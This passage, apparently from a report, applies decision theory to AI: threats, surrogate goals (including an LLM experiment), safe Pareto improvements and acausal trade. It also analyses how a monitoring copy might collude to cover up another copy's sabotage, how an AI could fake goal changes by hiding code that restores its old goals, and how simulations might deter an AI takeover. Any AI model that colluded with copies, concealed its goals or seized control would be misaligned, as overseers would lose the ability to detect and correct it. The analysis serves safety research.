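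| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat has arrived from a 95% accurate reader | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| The reader has finished, but the target doesn't know the result and can bind herself | Stays a payer | Binds herself to refuse | Refuses without binding |
| The threatener threatens everyone | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| XOR letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

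The theories therefore have no fixed ranking by how well they resist threats. EDT does worse than CDT with the XOR letter but better in the second row. The updateless agent has the best average in every row if her prior is accurate, but in the first row she loses 100 where the others lose 30. If she believed a threatener was 95% accurate when he was only 60% accurate, she would refuse and lose 40 on average instead of 18.

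### An AI that changes its own goals

An updateful AI could make itself refuse threats by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI might make giving in to blackmail extremely unpleasant for itself and let potential blackmailers see the change. In the threat game, giving in would then leave the AI worse off by 30 plus a penalty. If the penalty is above 70, even a causal reasoner prefers the threatened harm of 100, so it refuses after the threat arrives.

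This conflicts with a common expectation that a capable AI will protect its goals, because an AI that wants paperclips will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Miller and colleagues reply that the change can serve the original goal. They list three conditions that will probably hold in most such cases:

- The AI expects to do better by its *old* goals if it changes them.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
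- Those agents can at least partly observe its goals.

An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent wouldn't meet the second condition and would probably keep its goals. An updateless AI has less need to change its goals, since it can already refuse to give in to threats when that is the better policy.

An AI could also use the technique to make its threats more believable, by giving itself a strong dislike of failing to carry them out.

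The third condition is hard to meet. The AI benefits more from others believing it has changed than from really changing, so others will look for evidence that is difficult to fake. Even a real change might not last, because the AI could hide a program that later restores its old goals. As with the rewrites in the section on successors, a causal reasoner has a reason to change only to influence threateners who will read it after the change. The AI also has to specify what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues note that it would want to reject blackmail but might still want to be able to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

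In *Pascal's mugging*, someone threatens a harm so enormous that the target pays despite thinking it almost impossible. If the demand is 30 and an updateful target gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, the target will pay when the threatened harm is more than 30 trillion. The AI could protect itself by no longer caring about improbable harms when someone uses them as threats.

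In another example, a paperclip-maximising AI expects to meet enemies, so it visibly modifies itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of making more paperclips.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests a related approach, in which an agent adds a "meaningless" goal to its real ones in the hope that threats will target that goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn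 the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

In the threat game, suppose the agent gives in to 70% of threats. Each threat costs Bob, on average,

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51

With a surrogate goal, the second term disappears and Bob's expected loss falls to 21. If Alice loses 20 by carrying out either threat, she expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 from threatening Bob both before and after he adopts the surrogate goal, so she has no reason to resist the change. Bob doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, though he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. The surrogate goal protects him from the damage done when his agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, but he still gives up as much as before when his agent gives in.

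Because the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her one, Bob could tell his agent to give in slightly less often to threats against his business. But if a threatener doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, the agent would respond to that threatener differently from how Bob originally wanted.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a key obstacle, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what carrying out each threat would cost. Suppose some threateners would look foolish burning money, so that burning it costs them 30 instead of 20. They expect 15 from threatening Bob's business and only 12 from threatening to burn money, so they keep threatening his business. Bob could get them to switch to the surrogate threat, burning money,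 by giving in to it more than 75% of the time. But threateners for whom burning money costs only 20 would then expect more than 17.5, and more of them would make threats. He could instead give in to threats against his business less than 64% of the time, but that would leave some threateners worse off than before, which surrogate goals were meant to avoid.

Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. A person who claimed to mind burnt money as much as the ruin of their business would convince few people. An AI agent could be more convincing, since people can give it any goals, as Oesterheld noted in an interview with Daniel Filan. Humans facing a powerful AI might therefore have to use surrogate goals through an AI that negotiates for them, and the powerful AI would need some way to inspect that negotiator.

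### Language models as targets of threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old.

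In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the training text contains few truly pointless threats, because someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They then changed the prompts so that models would give in to some ordinary threats but not to pointless ones. The models' later behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond without those changes.

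The most reliable method had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat in its place, then responded to the rewritten version. Separating the steps matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless. Training GPT-3.5 on examples made its responses to the two kinds of threat match about as well as the three-step method did, and both methods did much better than only explaining surrogate goals in the prompt.

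The models might also have tried to stop people burning money when nobody was making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In scenarios without threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and the trained model's choices changed by about 9 points.

The experiment shows that developers can make a model treat two threats alike, at least when the model can only give in or refuse. It doesn't test the predictions in this section, because it doesn't vary how accurately the threatener predicts the model's response. Other researchers have threatened models with shutdown, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes these experiments as stress tests of whether a model respects its constraints or exploits the situation. A model could refuse in such a test because of its safety training,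 so a refusal wouldn't show that it had calculated that refusing was the better policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is *safe* if this is true no matter how the two sides would have played the original game, so they can accept it without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened.

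Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, with different payoffs from those used earlier. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, each expects to get 5. Neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth only 3. But the second driver also has an option called Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it alone, because swerving is always better for her. With a binding agreement, they can use it to improve every outcome:

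| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs (first, second) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the first swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers first write "drive on" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices together, and then follow rules they have already bound themselves to. If only the second has written "swerve", she concedes and the first gives her 3 of his payoff of 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both have written "drive on", a random device makes them both really drive on with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

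Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the drivers' incentives keep the same proportions. In both games, a driver does better by driving on if the chance that the other drives on is below one in six. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the drivers will write on paper what they would have done on the road. Neither driver then ends up worse off, whatever the two would have done.

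*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method, called *renegotiation*, for agents that act through programs. If the programs would otherwise reach an outcome that is bad for both sides, such as when one side refuses a threat and the other carries it out, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. They can do this only if both sides use programs built to renegotiate.

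All of these methods require commitments that both sides can trust, which the previous section showed are hard to arrange between humans and an AI. They also need room for improvement. In the earlier version of Chicken, the drivers get 0 and −1 if one swerves and −10 each if they crash. When one driver swerves, neither driver's payoff can be raised without lowering the other's, so the payoffs in those two outcomes must stay as they are. The drivers' incentives must also stay in proportion, which fixes the payoff for a crash as well, so no safe improvement of this kind exists. Payments between the drivers don't help, because the outcomes in which one swerves already give them the highest total they can reach.

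Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can remove this obstacle in nearly every game where the two sides' interests are not directly opposed. The players sell the outsider a contract, much like an insurance policy, whose value depends on what they write on paper. To use this method, a human and an AI would need an outsider rich enough to cover the stakes and willing to bet on how their dispute would end.

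## Can humans and a powerful AI trade acausally?

Acausal trade, unlike promises, threats and contracts, needs no contact between the parties. Each party does something the other would value, either because it predicts that the other will do the same or because the two reason so similarly that they will probably make the same choice. The parties might be two copies of an AI in separate data centres, or a human civilisation and an AI so far apart that no signal could ever pass between them.

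For such a trade to work, each side must predict the other or be correlated with it, and each must make its own act depend on that. Suppose humans have locked up an AI and would release it in exchange for half the universe. They can't tell whether it would keep the bargain, but they put the chance at 50% and release it, because an average of a quarter of the universe is better than their other prospects. They would also have released an AI that looked the same but meant to keep everything. Their decision therefore doesn't depend on what the AI would do, and the AI gets twice as much by breaking the bargain. Even an updateless AI would break it, just as it would take both boxes from someone who had filled them without predicting its choice. It cooperates only when a policy of cooperating gets it more of what it wants.

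Humans today can't predict a powerful AI well enough to trade with it in this way. Proposals for acausal trade therefore rely either on similarity between the parties or on future humans who can make the predictions using a powerful AI they control.

### Why an evidential AI might cooperate with its copies but not with humans

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, let s be the chance that the other party cooperates if the AI cooperates, and t the chance that the other party cooperates if the AI defects. Cooperating is worth 2s − 1 to the AI and defecting is worth 2t, so an evidential AI cooperates only if s exceeds t by more than one half, the 50-point gap from the section on self-knowledge. The probabilities below are illustrative.

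| Other party | s | t | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in the same situation | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Copy with a different prompt | 85% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Later model from the same company | 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Wary human | 60% | 55% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Trusting human | 95% | 90% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The AI cooperates with both copies and defects against everyone else, including the trusting human. She will almost certainly cooperate whatever the AI does, which increases what it gains by defecting against her.

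The gap between s and t is likely to be small for humans because a powerful AI could study their history, laws and messages, and its own choice would add little to that much better evidence. A human who could predict the AI's move with more than 75% accuracy would be in a stronger position. Like the programmers in the first section, she could get the AI to cooperate by making the same move she predicts, even if the two reason in entirely different ways.

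A smaller difference in probability is enough when the AI gives up little by cooperating. If the AI's cooperation raises the probability that a human cooperates by only 5 percentage points, the AI still cooperates as long as the human's cooperation is worth more to it than 20 times what it gives up.

Two evidential AIs may also disagree about how similar another agent must be for their own choices to be evidence about what that agent chooses. One might treat its choice as evidence about anyone who thinks about cooperation in roughly the same terms, while the other might do so only for programs nearly identical to itself. Both views seem consistent, so the disagreement could persist after reflection, as a difference in priors can.

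### Asking an AI to monitor its copies

Companies can use one copy of a model to check another copy's work for sabotage or forbidden shortcuts. Suppose two copies have each taken a shortcut, are reviewing each other's work, and care only about their own reward. A copy gains a reward of 2 if the other doesn't report it, and gives up a reward of 1 by not reporting the other. These are the payoffs of the twin dilemma, with "cooperating" meaning that the copies cover up for each other. Copies that reason causally report each other, while those that reason evidentially keep quiet, so the causal reasoner is the better monitor for the developer. Training a model to defect against its copies, as researchers did with Kimi K2.6, might make it a better monitor, though that experiment didn't test monitoring.

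Developers can make collusion less attractive. If they double the reward for reporting, the required gap rises from 50 points to 100, and even exact copies gain nothing by covering up. They can also use a different model as the monitor, or give the two copies such different tasks that one copy's choice is weak evidence of the other's.

It also helps if the monitor's own work isn't under review. An updateful evidential monitor that has read the other copy's work already knows what that copy did. If nobody is checking its own work, its silence can't be good news about its own prospects, so it reports the shortcut. An updateless monitor considers that it could have been the worker instead. If its prior gives the two roles equal odds, and it values reward equally in either role, a policy of silence is worth

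½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½

so it keeps quiet. One-way monitoring therefore works against evidential copies but not against updateless ones.

These calculations apply to copies that want reward for themselves. If both copies want the same change in the world, such as more freedom for AIs like them, even a monitor that follows causal decision theory has a reason not to report the other copy's sabotage, because the sabotage serves the monitor's goal too. In that case, a developer can't rely on the monitor's decision theory for protection.

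### Trades between worlds that humans win and worlds that they lose

Humans may keep control of the future or lose it to an AI with different goals. An AI that wins could leave the humans something, and humans who win could give something to the kind of AI that would have done the same for them. The two winners never meet, because they exist in different possible worlds, but each might work out what the other would do. The humans would have an advanced AI to help them do this, and the AI could study the people who built it.

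Suppose that, by an updateless AI's prior, humans win in 10% of worlds. There they give 1% of their resources to the AI's goals, provided they predict that it would have spared humans. Suppose also that the AI's goals are *linear*, meaning that it values each extra planet as much as the last. If it gives up a share y of its resources in the 90% of worlds where it wins, it gains from the deal when

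0.1 × 1% > 0.9 × y

that is, when y is below about 0.11%. This assumes that the humans predict it perfectly. At 75% accuracy, being generous raises its chance of payment by only 50 points, and the limit falls to about 0.06%.

Humans therefore can't buy half the universe in this way, but 0.11% of the reachable universe is vastly more than one planet. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes asking for just the Earth. At the same odds, the AI gives up one planet in 90% of worlds, so humans must offer more than nine planets in the other 10%. If they offer ten, the AI gains

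0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planets

on average, and humans lose the same amount. Humans with linear goals should refuse. The deal suits people who value the planet with their friends and children on it far more than they value ten distant ones, and Matolcsi concedes that it's a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who would want to fill every available planet with happy lives.

Whether an AI accepts depends on its decision theory and what it cares about. The table describes an AI that has already won and knows it isn't in a simulation.

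| AI | Most it would give up |
|---|---|
| Updateless | 0.11% |
| Evidential, and cares about worlds that humans won | 0.11%, if it believes those worlds exist |
| Evidential, and cares only about its own world | Nothing |
| Causal | Nothing |

An updateful AI that cares only about its own world has already learned which world that is. If it spares the Earth, it loses a planet, and any planets that humans give away are in worlds it doesn't care about. If it does care about those worlds and thinks they exist, sparing the Earth is evidence that humans there are helping with its goals. A causal AI doesn't treat this evidence as a reason to spare the Earth, since it can't influence those humans.

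Humans who win face the same problem. Once they know they have kept control, handing over ten planets benefits no one in their own world. They will hand the planets over only if they are updateless, if they care about other worlds and treat their own choice as evidence, or if they feel bound by something they said earlier.

### Offering rewards inside simulations

An AI that follows causal decision theory may respond to an offer of trade if it thinks it could be in a simulation, because its choice would then cause whatever the simulators do next. Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested it on an online message board in 2007. Nelson imagined that humans who succeeded in building a friendly AI would later simulate rogue AIs at the point of taking over, and that a simulated AI that attacked humans would never achieve its goals.

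The idea works best on an AI with a limited goal, such as finishing one long calculation. Suppose such an AI would have a 99% chance of success if it took over the Earth and a 95% chance if it left humans alone. If it is in a simulation and tries to take over, the simulators switch it off. It should leave humans alone when its chance of being in a simulation is above about 4%, because at that point trying to take over has a 0.99 × 0.96, or roughly 95%, chance of success.

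An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is harder to influence in this way, because it may not value simulated paperclips. Another objection is that a rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore such schemes before it looked at the outside world. If humans ran the simulations anyway, the rewritten AI would lose in all of them, so whether the rewrite was worthwhile would depend on the same 4%. Nelson's scheme also resembles a threat, and an updateless AI might have a policy of refusing threats.

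Matolcsi proposes a reward instead. Humans who have built a friendly superintelligence would simulate many societies on the verge of creating a powerful AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. They would watch what the AI did after a takeover. To earn the reward, it would have to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it failed, they would stop it and perhaps leave it a computer to run on.

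Let z be the AI's probability that it is in such a simulation. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is, and costs it one if it isn't, so even a causal AI spares them when

10z > 1 − z

that is, when z is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI must rewrite itself before it becomes much more intelligent or explores much of the universe. As it expands, it will grow more confident that it isn't in a simulation, since few simulators would build such a large world. A causal AI that learned this before rewriting itself would have no reason to spare anyone, but learning it afterwards would make no difference.

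### Does the number of simulations matter?

Nate Soares, one of the two researchers who proposed functional decision theory, had argued before Matolcsi's post that decision theory would not save humanity from a hostile AI. In the comments on the post, he objected that the simulations are irrelevant, because all that matters is how much humans can offer and in how many worlds.

The arithmetic largely supports him. Suppose humans win in 10% of worlds and run N simulations in each, dividing T planets equally among the AIs that behave well. If an AI counts every simulation and every real takeover equally, its chance of being in a simulation is N / (N + 9). Sparing humans is then worth

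N / (N + 9) × T / N = T / (N + 9)

and costs 9 / (N + 9). The AI spares them when T is above nine, whatever N is. An updateless AI that knew it wasn't in a simulation asked for the same price. The simulations don't lower the price, but they allow a causal AI to accept it.

Matolcsi agrees that an updateless AI would see no difference between receiving ten planets a million times and receiving ten million planets once. He keeps the simulations in his proposal because he thinks the first AI to take over could well reason causally, as he believes many people do. Another participant doubted that people reason causally, citing how they respond to threats. The simulations might also influence an AI that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is probably watching, without calculating expected values.

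A further objection is that an AI that won could run its own simulations, far more than humans could, so that a young AI would think it was probably in one of those. But if the young AI's choice makes no difference inside those simulations, they affect both options equally and give it no reason to prefer either. To change the young AI's decision, the victorious AI would have to reward ruthlessness. Matolcsi thinks that matching the humans' offer would take more resources than the AI would gain, because some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, and an AI with linear goals would not give up more than one to take it.

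### How often do humans win?

Soares also questioned the 10%. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate *branch* of reality. People who give humanity a 20% chance may be unsure only about how hard it is to build a safe AI. That difficulty could be the same in nearly every branch that starts from today, so humans might win in almost all of them or almost none.

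If humans need 75 lucky events to win, each with even odds, they win in only about one branch in 38 billion trillion. Humans in the winning branches could trade away everything they had and still struggle to get one star for humans in the other branches.

Matolcsi replies that he sees no reason to count only branches that start from today. An AI only needs to believe that civilisations like this one sometimes succeed, and those could have separated from ours 200 years ago. He and another commenter also argue that small events can change a lot within a lifetime. Whether a particular researcher is born may depend on one such event. If her work reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, that event has changed the odds by far more than Soares's estimate allows.

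Soares accepted that 75 events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, but his best guess was that they would not be enough if they began today. He added that survivors from earlier branches would have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose this one.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is updateless about. An AI that counts only the branches that exist will care how rare the survivors are. An AI that also ignores some of the results it has calculated could decide as if it did not yet know how hard it is to build a safe AI. It might then give humans a 20% chance of winning, even if it has since worked out that they never had a chance.

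### Whom to pay, and whether humans would

Humans who win would not know which AI had defeated their counterparts in other worlds. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. The same terms can still work. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of AI, so that each wins in 0.09% of worlds, and humans who win divide ten planets equally among them. Each kind receives a hundredth of a planet in 10% of worlds, an average of 0.001 planets, and gives up an average of 0.0009 planets by sparing the Earth. Both amounts are a thousandth of what they would be with only one kind of AI, so each kind still gains more than it gives up.

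Soares at first thought that survivors would mostly simulate AIs that never existed anywhere, and that a real AI could ignore their offers. He withdrew this argument after a private exchange with Matolcsi, because an AI that can't tell whether it is real or simulated should accept the offers anyway.

Soares's doubts about whether humans would give up planets are harder to answer. He suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones. If so, the survivors would rather keep their planets. Matolcsi replies that many people think saving the Earth in worlds that humans lose is obviously worth a few planets, and that these people could give the planets from their own share. He wants to promise this now because he expects to care less once he and his friends are safe.

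Another commenter compared this to a child promising to spend his adult income on comic books, a promise the adult can ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep it if it cost one hundred-millionth of his money. Someone commenting below Matolcsi's post suggested that a young AI that couldn't tell whether humans would keep their promise would put the chance at 50% and still accept. But at the odds used here, the AI would then need eighteen planets instead of nine, so an offer of ten would be too low.

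Leaving humans alive could also slow the AI's expansion, so it may give up more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one hundred-millionth of the resources within reach. At 10% odds, humans would have to offer more than nine times that loss. He thinks they could easily offer ten times as much, which would be just about enough to make up for a year's delay.

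Even if a deal succeeds, many people might die before it protects them. An AI racing to take control before its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction and accept a smaller reward. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI killed, but he admits that a few planets matter little compared with a better chance of controlling the universe.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

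The trades discussed so far are between humans and the AIs they might build. In 2017, Oesterheld proposed a much broader kind of cooperation, now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). On Earth, people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, so evidential reasoning rarely gives them a new reason to cooperate. But a large enough universe contains many agents who think about such choices much as we do and whom we will never observe, so our own decisions may be among our best evidence about theirs.

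Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. She can gain 1 by reducing it further, or use the same effort to create a happy, inventive society, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value art and discovery. One of those agents lives in a world full of art but with a great deal of suffering, which that agent could easily relieve. If each helps the other's cause, both do much better. Neither can affect the other, so a causal reasoner would help only her own cause. An evidential reasoner who values the distant agent's help at 100 would help if her doing so raised the chance that the other helps by more than one percentage point.

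Cooperation requires even less correlation when there are many players. In the twenty-player game from the section on successors, giving costs a player $5,000, and she gets $38,000 if all the others give. If the players are similar but not copies, she should give when her choice raises each other player's chance of giving by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 2,000 other players, the threshold would be an eighth of a percentage point.

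ECL also doesn't require that the parties can repay each other. Suppose Ann can help only Ben, Ben can help only Cara, and Cara can help only Ann. Ben can't repay Ann, but if all three reason alike, her decision to help him is evidence that Cara will help her. Oesterheld concludes that, to get the full benefit, all the participants should promote one shared goal, an impartially weighted sum of everything they value.

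The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many agents who reason in similar ways.
- Some of them have different goals, yet their decisions about whether to cooperate are still correlated.
- They care about what happens in distant places, since nobody here can benefit an agent who doesn't.
- People here can make a reasonable guess at what those agents value. Oesterheld suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve.
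- Helping costs little compared with what it is worth to them.
- The right decision theory takes account of correlation with agents who are similar but not identical.

The second assumption is the hardest to check. Agents who agree on everything have little need to trade, but agents with very different goals may also reason differently. FDT may not support the argument as well as EDT does, because it has no precise account of how decision procedures are linked when they are similar but not identical.

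### What a causal AI acting for humans would give up

If humans keep control, they may leave decisions about distant parts of the universe to an AI. Suppose it can spend 1 unit of what humans value to produce something worth 100 to distant agents, who face the same choice in reverse. If its decision raises the chance that they help by 10 points, an evidential AI expects

0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9

and helps. A causal AI keeps the 1 unit. By evidential standards, it gives up 9 units every time such an opportunity arises. By its own standards it gives up nothing, because distant agents will do whatever they were going to do.

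Humans who are unsure which decision theory is right would have to weigh a possible gain of 9 against a possible loss of 1. If they measure both in the same units, helping is better once they think evidential reasoning is more than 10% likely to be correct. A causal AI that is certain of its own theory would not make this comparison for them.

A causal AI could still arrange trades among the branches that follow a quantum event if it binds itself beforehand, because its commitment would cause what it does in all of them. But as with the rewrites in the section on successors, the commitment wouldn't cover distant regions or branches that had already separated, so rewriting itself early could permanently lose it the trades with them. Oesterheld therefore suggests that perhaps the most important practical step is to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

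ECL might also help humans who had lost control. An evidential AI with no reason to cooperate with the humans around it could still have reason to cooperate with distant civilisations, and many of those might dislike seeing another species destroyed. A commenter on Matolcsi's post guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thought that sparing humans would take so few resources that it would be worthwhile even if the true share were one in a thousand.

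Soares thinks civilisations tend to fail together, which would leave few survivors to trade for the rescue of the many that failed. He expects any rescue to come from aliens close enough to deal with the AI directly, and the result to be "weird rather than nice". An AI that spared humans to please someone else would give that party what it wanted, which might be a thriving Earth or might equally be a small reserve or a stored record of human minds.

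## Is a different decision theory a different set of values, and would reflection remove it?

An AI could want exactly what its developers want and still pay a blackmailer they would have refused. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether one decision theory is correct. If one is, a capable AI might discover it, much as it might discover a theorem. If none is, the AI and its developers may differ without either being mistaken, and further reflection need not make them agree.

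### Is there a fact about which theory is correct?

A *realist* about rationality thinks there are facts about what an agent should do, beyond the facts about what would happen if she did it. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, argues that people who deny this can't consistently say that CDT is wrong and some newer theory is right. He compares those who try to atheists who eagerly follow debates about which god is the true one.

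Garfinkel points out that defining the correct theory as the one whose followers win doesn't single out a theory. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying slightly more than a billion dollars. Buying it maximises expected winnings, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. Someone who maximises the expected square root of her money would refuse the ticket, and both people obey the standard axioms of expected utility.

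Which decision theory does best also depends on what one imagines changing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each. If only one of them had been born with a different rule, she would defect and get 2, so defecting looks better. If both had been born with it, they would get 0 each, so cooperating looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz, whom Garfinkel quotes, answers that a causal theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the agent doesn't control what is in the opaque box.

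One commenter on the post suggested that most advice of this sort is just factual. "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" is a claim about where the bakery is, and "if you want the million, be someone who takes one box" could be a similar claim. Garfinkel's test is whether a listener could accept every fact and still intelligibly disagree with the advice. This is possible in Newcomb's problem, since causal and evidential theorists agree on how much one-boxers and two-boxers win on average but still disagree about which choice is rational. Either one side is missing a further fact, or each is committed to a different comparison and neither is mistaken.

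### Judging an act and choosing what to build

Academic decision theorists mostly look for a *criterion*, a statement of what makes an act rational, while AI researchers more often want a *procedure*, an algorithm that a machine can run. Someone who accepts a criterion can have reason to install a procedure that violates it. Garfinkel gives the example of a causal theorist choosing an algorithm for an AI that will face Newcomb problems and can't modify itself. The theorist would not recommend an algorithm that always does what CDT says, because installing one that one-boxes causes predictors to fill the box. Partly for this reason, Garfinkel gives less than a 10% chance that research on the correct criterion will help to avoid large-scale accidental harm from AI.

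Some people go further and say the rival criteria would mostly recommend building the same AI. The table tests this claim. In every row, the designers want the best outcome, choose the AI's behaviour once, and can't change it later.

| What the AI will face | Causal designers build | Evidential designers build | Updateless designers build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor who examines the finished AI, then fills the boxes | A one-boxer | A one-boxer | A one-boxer |
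| A threatener who reads the finished AI with 95% accuracy | A refuser | A refuser | A refuser |
| The XOR letter, from a predictor who examines the finished AI | A refuser | A refuser | A refuser |
| Counterfactual mugging, on a coin the designers already know landed tails | A refuser | A refuser | A payer |
| A twin dilemma against an AI from another team that reasons as they do, when neither team can see the other's AI | A defector | A cooperator | A cooperator |

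The claim holds when other parties respond to the finished AI. It fails when the link was in place before the designers chose, as it was for the successors that agents build for themselves. Even if such links are rare, they could account for most of what is at stake. Suppose the criteria agree on 99 of every 100 dealings an AI has, with 1 unit at stake in each, and disagree on the other one, with 1,000 units at stake. They then disagree about 1,000 of every 1,099 units, or 91% of the total.

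Defenders of FDT also object to the distinction itself. They say that what makes a decision good is the same question for a machine as for a brain. If people could copy their own minds, a supporter of CDT would have to decide whether to defect against a copy of herself, and her criterion for a good decision would determine what she did.

An AI that can redesign itself is also one of the designers in the table, and it will choose its successor by whatever criterion its training left it with. Even if its human designers agreed on a procedure, they could have passed on a criterion without meaning to.

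### Agreeing about what is good

Wei Dai replied to Garfinkel that few people deny all facts about what one should do. He more often meets people who believe in facts about rationality but not in facts about morality. His own list, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, shows how the two can separate:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
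2. Such facts exist and motivate most minds, but only in part, so beings end up with some shared values and some of their own.
3. There are no such facts, but there are right and wrong ways of turning emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection leads to one stable result.
5. Reflection doesn't even do that. Where a person ends up might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee first, or on the order in which she met the arguments.
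6. There are no facts about what anyone should do, including facts about which decision theory is rational.

The fourth and fifth alternatives allow for a correct decision theory in a world without moral facts. The list omits the reverse, a world with moral facts but no correct decision theory, which seems just as coherent. Two AIs in such a world might both know that relieving famine is good and want to do it. In Newcomb's problem, one would take one box and the other would take both, each hoping to raise more money for famine relief, so they would have no moral disagreement to resolve.

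Garfinkel warns that it's hard to accept moral facts while rejecting facts about rationality, or the reverse. Critics of moral realism ask what moral facts could be made of, and why minds shaped by natural selection would be good at detecting them. Both questions apply to facts about rationality too. The evolutionary worry may be worse for decision theory, since our ancestors had little experience with near-perfect predictors or exact copies of themselves. These questions give us reason to doubt both sorts of fact, but they don't show that one can't exist without the other.

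An observer could describe many differences in decision theory as differences in values by attributing extra values to the agents. A causal reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem if she would give up more than $1,000 to be the sort of person who does. An updateful agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging if she still cares about the branch where the coin landed heads as much as she did before the toss. But these extra values concern acts, or worlds that never happened, so two agents could rank every outcome in the actual world identically and still count as having different values. A developer who had checked only which outcomes an AI wants would miss the difference.

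An AI with a different decision theory can behave the same way as one with different values. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) describes two hypothetical AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide not to occupy many star systems. Angel-4 might hold back because of acausal trade, and DeepSaint-2 simply because it thinks expanding would be wrong. If Angel-4 then became convinced that its trading partners didn't exist, it would start to expand, but DeepSaint-2 would not.

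### Would a moral discovery move an updateless AI?

An updateless AI fixes its policy from a prior, so it may decide what to do before it learns any moral facts there are. Whether those facts could still influence it depends on what it wanted at the start. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish two motives. Someone may want to help the poor and also think this is best. Or she may help them because she wants to do whatever is best, in which case she would stop if she learned that something else was better.

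An updateless AI with the latter motive has a prior over moral views and a policy for what to do after each argument it might encounter. If nobody else's behaviour depends on how it would respond, its best policy is to act on what it learns, as an updateful AI would.

Things change when somebody predicts its response. Suppose a neighbour who predicts perfectly will give help worth 100, but only if it foresees that the AI will later build it a monument, even if the AI has concluded by then that such monuments are wrong. The AI's prior gives this conclusion a probability of 20%. Building would then do harm h, and otherwise it costs nothing. A policy of building regardless is worth

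100 − 0.2h

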